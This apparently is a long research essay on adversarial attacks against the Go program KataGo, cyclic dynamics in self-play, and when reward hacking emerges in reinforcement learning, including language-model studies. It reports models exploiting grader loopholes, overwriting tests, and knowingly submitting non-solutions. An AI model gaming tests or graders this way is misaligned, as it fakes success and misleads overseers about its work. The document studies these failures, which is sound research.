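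The researchers froze KataGo's weights and trained an adversary against it. The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo had, but with a much smaller network that started from random weights. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights. It first played early versions of KataGo, and whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

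The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the scoring rules in use, a few stray stones in KataGo's territory canceled its points there, and the game ended once both players had passed. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers repeated the attack on the new version and got a different adversary.

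The new adversary leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. A human can easily avoid the trap by capturing the small group inside the ring first. The researchers call this the cyclic attack, but "ring attack" avoids confusion with the cycles of strategies discussed below.

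| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from 50 games each. Still, ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so search is not a practical defense. KataGo was also given a billion visits on five positions from lost games that it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

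Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on one V100 graphics card, or 14 percent of the estimate for KataGo. Under a later estimate for KataGo, the share is 10 percent. The difference in the number of games is larger, since the adversary played about 1 million and KataGo played 56.6 million. Most of the adversary's computing went to games late in training, in which KataGo searched heavily.

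People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several top Go programs.

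The adversary is a poor player. A bot running it played over 2,300 games on the same server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

The ring attack came late in the adversary's own training. After about 220 million of its 545 million steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building large groups that were about to run out of empty points, usually without a ring. Rings became its main method at around 270 million steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. An adversary's strategy can therefore change in stages over a long run even when the opponent doesn't learn, although here the researchers kept making the opponent stronger.

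### Three defenses and their results

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still using ring attacks.

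Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. The second defense was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defense was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and might therefore fail to recognize a large ring.

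| Defense | New adversary | Search by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ninth adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
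| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained | 512 visits | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones that it expects to win back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games and the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. The researchers then adapted an older adversary and won again, using less computing than one graphics card can do in a year.

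The arms race had a similar result. With a little search, the final KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still beat it often. The separately trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, also found a ring attack. It won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, so the defense made new attacks harder. The high percentage for the transformer reflects its short training. Most of that computing went into the original adversary, which the researchers only had to adapt.

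While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues also found an environment exploit involving the limit on game length. The training program stopped games on a full-size board after 900 moves and scored them as they stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to this limit, where it might win from a position it would have lost if play had continued. Counting games that reached the limit as losses cut their share from 59 to 22 percent. These games disappeared only when the researchers penalized reaching the limit more heavily than the worst normal defeat.

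*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original attack on KataGo as a leading example of this kind of vulnerability, but the citation is not a new test. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo was already starting to release larger networks, so their win rates don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. They do show that three reasonable repairs, including one that involved well over a year of training, left it open to new attacks that took little compute.

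### Why did KataGo's self-play leave the gap?

Self-play trains a program on positions from its own games. Rings are rare in normal Go, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. Wu suspects that as information spreads through the network around a ring, the network can't detect that the information has come back to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe.

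Even when a ring appears in self-play, KataGo learns little from it unless the opponent attacks it. The opponent uses the same network and presumably also overestimates the ring's safety, so it doesn't attack. The ring survives, and the result of the game then seems to confirm that it was safe.

Suppose that a vulnerable ring appears in a fraction $a$ of games and that the opponent punishes it with probability $b$. In $N$ games, the program sees the mistake punished about

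$$N \times a \times b$$

times. With KataGo's 56.6 million games and invented values of one in 1,000 for $a$ and one in 10,000 for $b$, this happens about six times in the whole run. The adversary raises both numbers, because it steers nearly every game toward a ring and then tries to capture it.

Box surfing was rare too, but a seeker that rode a box by accident could immediately see over the wall, regardless of what its network predicted. A ring attack succeeds only after a long series of moves that score badly if the program evaluates the ring as safe. This may be why self-play found box surfing but not the ring attack. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, so those that remain are likely to be hard to find through self-play.

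Other agents trained through self-play have had exploitable weaknesses too. Before the work on Go, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against Bansal and colleagues' simulated humanoids. Those humanoids were weaker than people, so their failures could have come from limited skill, which can't explain KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack that won 90 percent of games against a copy of AlphaZero playing without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

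The published hide-and-seek curves cannot rule out similar gaps, because they record games between teams that trained together. The final hiders had learned to counter the seekers they trained against. A new seeker trained only against a frozen copy of those hiders might find a way to beat them that none of the earlier seekers had tried.

### How training can go around in circles

Besides missing weaknesses, self-play can cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors, where players keep beating the latest opponent without becoming any harder to beat. If the current player always chooses rock, a new player trained against it learns to always choose paper and wins every game. The next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. After 300 rounds of training, each new player has beaten its predecessor in every game, but the 300th is as easy to beat as the first.

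The same thing can happen with mixed strategies. Against a player that chooses rock half the time, paper 30 percent of the time and scissors 20 percent, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per game on average, while rock earns −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Training therefore pushes the next player toward paper, although playing too much paper will make it vulnerable to scissors. Only an equal mix of all three prevents an opponent from winning more than it loses on average.

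Keeping older versions as opponents reduces this problem, and the same game shows by how much. Suppose each new player finds the best reply to an opponent drawn at random from all earlier ones, and switches moves whenever its present move is tied with another for best. Starting from rock, the players choose paper twice, then scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. Against a random draw from the first $n$ players, the best that any opponent can do is

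$$\frac{1}{n}\ \text{points per game}.$$

After nine rounds the group has four rocks, two papers and three scissors. Rock and paper each earn 1/9 of a point per game against it, and scissors loses. After 99 rounds the best opponent gains about 0.01 points per game. Each player is still easy to beat, because it always makes the same move. The group is hard to beat only when players are drawn at random from all of it, so a developer who keeps only the last player gains nothing.

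George Brown described this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951. Wang and colleagues note that idealized forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs assume that the player finds the best reply in every round. KataGo could search for better play only from positions that came up in its own games, and the ring attack was not among them.

### Skill and cycles in the same game

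Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that ordinary self-play assumes a player that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where one strength rating per player determines who wins each match. In a purely cyclic game, every strategy scores zero on average against all the others, and a long series of improvements over the latest opponent can produce no overall improvement.

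Most games have some of both. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average score of player $v$ against player $w$, and let $f(v)$ be the average score of $v$ against everyone in a fixed population. One can then write

$$\phi(v,w) = \big(f(v)-f(w)\big) + c(v,w).$$

The term in large brackets is the transitive part, the difference in strength between the two players. The rest, $c(v,w)$, is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every player. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this division is unique. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends it to all two-player games, including cooperative ones.

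Suppose, for example, that KataGo always beats a human amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary, so the winner of each match scores 1. The adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and loses the rest, so it scores 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. Each player's strength is its average score against all three players, counting a match against itself as zero. This gives strengths of 0.018 for KataGo, 0 for the amateur and −0.018 for the adversary.

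| Match | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo against amateur | 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Amateur against adversary | 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Adversary against KataGo | 0.946 | −0.036 | 0.982 |

These three players form an almost exact rock-paper-scissors cycle, but the result depends on the population. Adding 999 more human players, all of whom lose to KataGo, raises KataGo's strength to 0.997, and its loss to the adversary barely affects that figure. A rating based on many opponents can therefore be accurate as an average and still fail to show that one opponent beats the player nearly every game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real games on a range from fully transitive to fully cyclic, and a single rating per player can describe only the transitive end.

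Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies between these extremes form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many moderately strong strategies each have a counter, and narrows toward the tip because fewer strategies are close to perfect play. They argue that chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 all have this shape and that the cycles can be extremely long.

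This helps explain why self-play often works so well. Training may cycle among strategies of middling strength for a while, but if the strategies also keep getting stronger, they reach a level where less cycling is possible. That improvement isn't guaranteed, and *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that methods that improve a strategy gradually often stagnate in the cyclic part.

Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the idea that matches involving very strong players are mostly transitive. KataGo is near the top of any human ranking, yet it loses to a player near the bottom. A defender of the spinning top picture could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play, so its strength relative to people doesn't place it near the tip. That is plausible, but it makes the picture less useful. Nobody can calculate perfect play in Go, so a developer can't tell from a program's rating whether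 it is past the wide part.

### Would a larger population close the gap?

Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training against a population, especially a varied one, because a strategy that has to beat many styles at once is less likely to go in circles. A collection of past versions might not have been enough for KataGo, because it couldn't learn to defend rings by playing versions that had never learned to attack them. AlphaStar went further than using past versions by training against a league that included specialized opponents.

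Another method, policy-space response oracles, finds the mixture of existing players that is hardest to beat, trains a new player against that mixture, adds the new player to the population and repeats. Both groups that attacked KataGo suggest methods of this kind, but neither tested one on KataGo. Wang and colleagues expect these methods to need more computation than ordinary self-play.

The nine-round arms race is the closest test of training against a population. KataGo's training data still included games from every earlier round, so KataGo was practicing against a small population of dedicated attackers, and it learned to beat them. A new attacker then found a variant that none of the earlier ones had used. A population soon contains every move in rock-paper-scissors, but Go has far too many strategies for a population to contain them all.

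Compute also limits the size of the population. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, so they want ways to find attacks with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a policy fails, without training an adversary.

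### Missing opponents or poor generalization?

The adversary found the ring attack through reinforcement learning, with a smaller network than KataGo's and less than 2 percent as many games. This kind of learning can therefore find the attack, and self-play missed it because no player in KataGo's games had an incentive to look for it. KataGo also learned to stop the original attack once a tiny fraction of its games began with rings. On this view, long self-play can miss loopholes because of the opponents it provides, and more games against the same kind of opponent would do little to help.

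The later defenses complicate this explanation. By 2024 KataGo had seen many rings, and in the arms race it had faced opponents that built them on purpose. It still lost to rings with a different size, location or inner group, although a person who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others just as easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned did not carry over smoothly between variants. The transformer had the same weakness, so they suspect the cause is either this style of self-play training or deep learning more generally, but their experiments can't determine which.

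Missing opponents therefore explain well why KataGo was vulnerable in 2022, but not why it remained vulnerable after the repairs. A stronger set of opponents can expose a weakness that a program would never have met in self-play. The program may then learn to handle only the versions of that weakness it has seen, so the next attacker would still be able to find a slightly different one after each repair.

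## Do late exploits appear in other kinds of reinforcement learning?

Box surfing became useful only after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, and KataGo kept its weakness because it never faced an opponent in self-play that had a reason to attack rings. Both cases suggest that agents' late discoveries depend on their opponents. But programs that train alone on an unchanging task also exploit their environments. If some of those exploits also appear late, something other than an adapting opponent must be able to delay them.

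### Larger networks and longer training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what makes such failures worse. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for these tasks and paired each with a true reward. They trained agents only on the flawed rewards, then measured the agents' performance on both.

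In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars drive at 20 meters per second while the agent's car stands still on the ramp. The average speed is 400/21, or about 19 meters per second. If the car merges and all 21 cars slow down to 18, the average drops to 18, even though no car is stuck. Larger networks learned to park on the ramp, while small ones learned to merge with little disruption.

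Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size while the flawed reward jumped, and the agent's behavior became qualitatively different. These shifts resemble the stages of hide-and-seek, but each point on the curves is a separate agent with a network of a different size. The results therefore show that a somewhat larger network can learn a very different strategy, but not that an agent can change its strategy partway through training.

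The researchers also varied how finely agents could control their actions and how well they could observe the world. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections had a similar but weaker effect.

They varied training time only in Riverraid. The true reward favored staying alive and flying smoothly, and the flawed one gave smoothness too little weight. Both rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the flawed one kept rising. Increasing the network's size did not cause this fall, with what seems to be the same flawed reward.

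This decline can happen without any agent discovering a trick. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a general explanation. Early in training, a high score on an imperfect measure usually goes with real quality, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward unusual behavior that the measure scores inaccurately. This kind of failure can appear late in training without an opponent, but it develops gradually, unlike a seeker's use of a box to get over a wall, which either works or doesn't.

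Some Riverraid agents exploited a simulator bug that let them halt the plane at the start of a level while the game went on. This earned a high score under a reward for surviving without shooting. Pan and colleagues don't say when in training this appeared.

### A bug in Q*bert

The best example of an exploit in a single-player game that can be roughly dated involves a bug in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play eight Atari games. This method selects among altered copies of a network instead of judging individual actions. In each round, a program made 798 slightly different copies of the network, played one game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

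In one of three Q*bert runs, the player learned to finish the first level and then jump around seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why. They also saw a player repeatedly jump off the edge to lure an enemy after it, because killing the enemy earned enough points to replace the lost life. Luring the enemy is an unforeseen use of the rules as coded, like box surfing, whereas the blinking platforms are a programming fault.

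The published scores show that the exploit appeared after the early part of training. The researchers tested each of the three networks within the first two hours of a ten-hour run and again at the end. In the first test, each network got exactly the same score in all 30 of its games, and the best scored 8,000. A game that uses the bug can reach about a million points, so none of the networks was using it in those early tests. At the end, one network averaged 263,242 points, though it triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games.

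Q*bert's enemies follow a fixed program, so no learning opponent gave the agent a reason to exploit the bug. Instead, the agent's own skill changed. In the exploiting run, it finished the first level before triggering the bug, which a beginner probably could not have done. An agent's progress can therefore bring it into situations it has rarely met before, which is part of what the hiders did for the seekers.

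The training method may also have helped. The best copy in each round contributes about 8 percent of the change to the next network, however large its lead, so one lucky game can have a noticeable effect. In hide-and-seek, PPO averaged a lucky ride with thousands of other games. Still, one run out of three shows only that a late exploit is possible without a learning opponent.

### How rarity affects the wait in language models

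Most of the dated cases from 2025 and 2026 involve language models, which start training with a great deal of knowledge. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. Each update, called a step, often uses a few hundred attempts.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test of how a behavior's rarity affects how long it takes to emerge in training. The company asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word, without saying in the instructions that the word mattered.

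| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but by less than the toy model of box surfing would suggest. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took only about four times as long, whereas the toy model predicts 20 times. One possible reason is that many algorithms for training language models divide each advantage by the spread of scores within a group of attempts. For a reward that an attempt either gets or doesn't, with probability $p$, this spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When success is rare the spread is small, so dividing by it makes each success count for more. The growth equation becomes

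$$\frac{dp}{dt} = r\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2},$$

and the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half is

$$t = \frac{2}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right) \approx \frac{2}{r\sqrt{p_0}}.$$

A behavior that starts 100 times rarer then takes about ten times as long. For "copper" and "forgotten", the formula predicts a ratio of 5.7, fairly close to the observed 4.1. OpenAI also rescaled the advantages in hide-and-seek, but their spread there reflected everything that happened in thousands of games, so a rare ride got no comparable boost.

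The data are too coarse to confirm the formula. All the starting frequencies correspond to whole numbers of hits in 640 stories, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to emerge and that rarer ones just take longer. This goes beyond what the experiment tested, since even its rarest word appeared about once in 640 stories. A behavior that occurs once in ten million attempts would almost certainly never appear in a run of 100 steps with 128 attempts each, which is 12,800 attempts in total.

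The delay also depended on what other reward the model could earn. In other runs, the company gave the model detailed writing rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model got credit only for following every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps. It took 77 steps when the task let the model keep improving a little at a time. Banning the letter "v" sped up the hack even though it made "silver" a violation, apparently because the ban also ruled out many ordinary words and made the official task harder.

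This suggests that when the hiders locked the ramps, the seekers could no longer gain anything by getting better at using them, which left more to gain from box surfing. A badly chosen task, like an opponent, can keep an agent from earning reward in the intended way.

### Honest solutions first, hacks later

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model through training with a grader that had three loopholes. One let a program pass a test without computing the answer by supplying an object that counts as equal to anything. The model saw only the programming problem, with no mention of the loopholes. A complete set of tests measured true success but did not affect the reward.

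The share of solutions that passed the complete tests rose to 49 percent near step 100, then collapsed to 12 percent. The share that passed the flawed grader climbed to 86 percent. Hacking reached a quarter of all attempts at about step 164 and approached a ceiling near 65 percent over the last 60 steps of the run. Someone who stopped training at step 100 would have had the model at its best and seen little sign of the later hacking.

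At saved checkpoints, the researchers also questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions and had two other AI models score its answers. By their threshold, the model began to judge correctness at about step 27, predict what the grader would accept at about step 47, and explain how to exploit the grader at about step 103. Among checkpoints with little hacking so far, a higher combined score on these questions was associated with much more hacking 20 steps later.

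The first hack occurred before step 164. In an example from step 40, the model already uses the object that equals everything, but its reasoning treats this as a proper solution. By step 140, it acknowledges that the program doesn't solve the problem and submits it anyway. Like the date for box surfing, step 164 marks when the behavior became common, not when it first occurred.

Nobody was adapting to the model during these stages. The researchers then took on that role at about step 180, when they copied the model and closed two of the three loopholes. Sixty steps later, hacks using the remaining loophole made up between 49 and 61 percent of attempts, depending on which loophole was left open. The model had to switch exploits, as the seekers did once hiders secured the ramps, although here the designers had built the alternatives into the grader.

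In another copy, the researchers replaced the flawed grader with the complete tests. Hacking dropped from 40 percent of attempts to 6 percent within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps they brought the flawed grader back, and hacking again passed a quarter of attempts, this time in 22 steps rather than 164. Beigi and colleagues link this quick return to the model's answers to their questions, which had barely changed while it was behaving honestly. The 3 percent of attempts that were still hacks may also have sped up the return, because training could reinforce them immediately.

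### Planted, hinted at or discovered?

An exploit that researchers describe in the instructions is different evidence from one that a model finds alone. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways that models could learn the same exploit. Each model had to combine given numbers to reach a target value. It received one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it could rewrite both. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

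The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of these examples, fewer than 200, contained cheating. o4-mini had occasionally cheated without being asked when it failed to find a solution, and the filter kept those examples because they passed the test. Several of the previously resistant models began to cheat within 100 steps. In two of them, cheating peaked at between 80 and 90 percent of attempts during training, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

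In training sets of 2,000 examples, models also started cheating sooner when 10 or 20 percent of the examples showed cheating than when 5 percent did. The examples influenced how the models cheated, too. One model that learned from them overwrote the test so that it always passed, while a model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning changed the target number to one it could reach. The second case is closer to box surfing because nobody had shown the model what to do.

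In Anthropic's best-known study of reward hacking, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks taken from Anthropic's production training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, explain that those models were given knowledge of the hacks in advance, either in the prompt or through training on invented articles, papers and blog posts. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of reward hacking than about how long a model takes to discover a hack.

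Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the design with four open models: two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the hacks and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most settings. When the only information about the hacks came from about 70,000 invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them. Answers to separate questions showed that all four models had learned about the hacks from the documents, but before reinforcement learning, and without a hint in the prompt, they almost never used them.

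A model can therefore know a trick and still take a long time to start using it, because training acts only on what the model tries. For the same reason, a model that doesn't hack in one setting may still learn to hack in another. In 2026, GPT-OSS 120b did learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints, when it trained on a wider variety of exploitable coding tasks arranged to encourage exploration. Kimi K2.5, another large open model, learned to hack in the same way but less readily, having started with a weaker tendency to do so.

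Longer training did not always mean more hacking. In several of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, a model learned to hack, its reward then collapsed to almost nothing, and with further training it learned to hack again more firmly. The researchers have no explanation for this. They also penalized models more the further they moved from their starting behavior, and in one set of runs with Olmo 32B, hacking appeared sooner when this penalty was smaller.

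EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is the strongest counterexample to the idea that language models quickly hack whatever they can. EleutherAI trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and put clues to the exploits in the problem descriptions. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In a sample run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of it came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

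EleutherAI suspects that a tendency to hack doesn't transfer readily between problems in Qwen 3 models. With 26 types of exploit, what a model learns on one problem may not help on the next, so each type stays rare for longer.

### The same model can hack early or late

Other Qwen 3 models did learn to hack when a single exploit worked on every problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader gave full reward if that version passed. In the remaining runs, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed the visible examples, which encouraged the model to hard-code the examples' answers.

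Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. If $H_t$ is the share of hacks at step $t$, the onset is

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

The starting frequency of hacks did not determine the time of onset. In one comparison, the model that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset. This doesn't contradict the experiment with planted words, which changed only the word and kept the model and task the same. In a coding task, onset also depends on how well the model can earn reward honestly and whether a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely.

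Onset also varied considerably by chance. The researchers trained each of eight combinations of model, problem order and training settings ten times with different seeds. They then used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent for one combination. The main hide-and-seek curves average only three runs, so if box surfing varied as much between seeds, another set of runs could easily put its onset tens of millions of episodes earlier or later.

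The order of the problems made an even larger difference. Starting with the easiest ones brought hacking sooner than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for the end, when honest successes are too rare to compete with hacks. They also trained a simulator on ten runs of the small model, and it predicted when hacking would take over in the larger one with an average error of about 11 percent. They used it to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came on average 96.6 percent later with these orders than with four standard ones.

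More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, which would make sense if the obstacle is that hacks are rare. If one attempt in 200 is a hack, the chance of seeing at least one hack on a problem is about 8 percent with 16 attempts and about 27 percent with 64. But Deng and colleagues count steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as much data as a step with 16, so hacking that starts at an earlier step doesn't necessarily start after fewer attempts.

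At a learning rate less than half the usual one, the real and simulated onsets matched exactly. Hacking probably never took over in any of those runs, because the researchers record the last step as the onset when a run has none. Excluding this setting raises the simulator's average error from 11 to 13 percent.

### Why the wait can be so short

| Study | Where the exploit came from | How soon hacking took hold |
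|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Planted reward that the prompt never mentioned | 11 to more than 100 steps to reach half of the stories |
| Beigi and colleagues | Loopholes in the grader, no hints | About 164 steps to reach a quarter of attempts |
| Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone | Loophole visible in the files | Two of eight models learned to cheat |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after worked examples | Fewer than 200 examples of cheating | Within 100 steps in several models |
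| Golechha and colleagues | Descriptions in prompts or documents | All four models learned with prompts, two of four with documents alone |
| EleutherAI | Loopholes with clues in the problems | Very slowly, if at all |
| Deng and colleagues | Loopholes that the prompt partly revealed | Varied with the recipe and the seed |

These experiments are far smaller than hide-and-seek. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues contain 19.3 million attempts in total, about a twentieth of the number of hide-and-seek games played before box surfing appeared. The average run has about 59,000 attempts. "Forgotten" took over in Prime Intellect's experiment after roughly 1,400 stories.

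Pretraining is the main reason language models can exploit their environments early in reinforcement learning. A language model has read large amounts of code, including tests and probably ways of faking them, so it may produce a complete hack in one attempt before reinforcement learning begins. Training then only has to make the hack more common. The examples in *Countdown-Code* similarly made cheating likely enough for training to reinforce it.

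Pretraining explains only part of the difference. Many of these hacks are only a few lines long, and the grader rewards them as soon as the model submits its program. A surfing seeker had to complete five steps over dozens of timesteps before it saw a hider. A language model might also need a long time to learn an equally long plan if it got no reward along the way.

A pretrained model can sometimes find an exploit without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The environment hid the solution where they could find it, but they often played several games, with both wins and losses, before using it. After one hack they were much more likely to hack again. Some of this increase may be selection, because a model that is inclined to hack will tend to do so both the first time and later. The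 seekers in *AgentGarten* also improved by keeping notes between games.

Whether 164 steps counts as late depends on the comparison. It is almost immediate next to 380 million games, but Beigi and colleagues saw hacking take hold in the last part of their run, after the model had improved at the real task for about the first 100 steps. Pretraining reduces the amount of training before hacking appears, but the early part of a run can still be misleading.

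### What happens when language models play each other?

All of these language models faced a grader that didn't learn, though researchers sometimes changed it. Self-play between language models is closer to hide-and-seek. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model plays both sides of turn-based, zero-sum language games, much as one policy controlled both the hiders and the seekers. The model gets feedback only at the end of a game.

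This can make training unstable, because one set of weights has to serve two opposed goals while the opponent keeps changing. *SPIRAL* addresses the problem by estimating advantages separately for each role. For example, if the player who moves first wins 60 percent of games between equally good players, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2. An algorithm that compares both with zero overrates the first player's moves and underrates the second's because of turn order. Comparing each player with the average for its own role removes this error.

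*SPIRAL* shows that self-play with language models can work, but not whether a self-play opponent would bring out late exploits. METR (2026) investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but that incident doesn't show this either, because it happened in evaluation runs and doesn't show when in training the behavior emerged.

An exploit can appear late without an opponent, as the Q*bert run and the coding model of Beigi and colleagues both show. Long training alone isn't enough to produce one, since some models never used an exploit during their runs. An opponent adds a continuing source of new situations. In a fixed task, a model's own progress can create a few of these, but the task stops changing when the model stops improving. In self-play, the other side can change the task again, as the hiders did by locking the ramps.

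## How far did training carry the agents from their early behavior?

Over the hide-and-seek run, the agents went from moving at random to locking all the movable objects in the arena in place before the search began. OpenAI also tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, and those results were much less impressive.

### Five tests in the same world

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports five tests that kept the simulator, the actions and the kinds of objects from hide-and-seek but gave the agent a different task. The researchers compared three starting points: a network pretrained on hide-and-seek, one pretrained with the count-based novelty reward, and one with random weights. In most of the tests, they reset the last layer of the pretrained networks, which had turned internal signals into actions for the old task, before fine-tuning the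 networks (training them further) on the new task. If the pretraining is relevant to the new task, the network should learn faster or reach a higher score.

| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find and lock one box among six random rooms, then go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both alternatives |
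| Construction From Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four target sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder from eight boxes | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower learning |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty pretraining |

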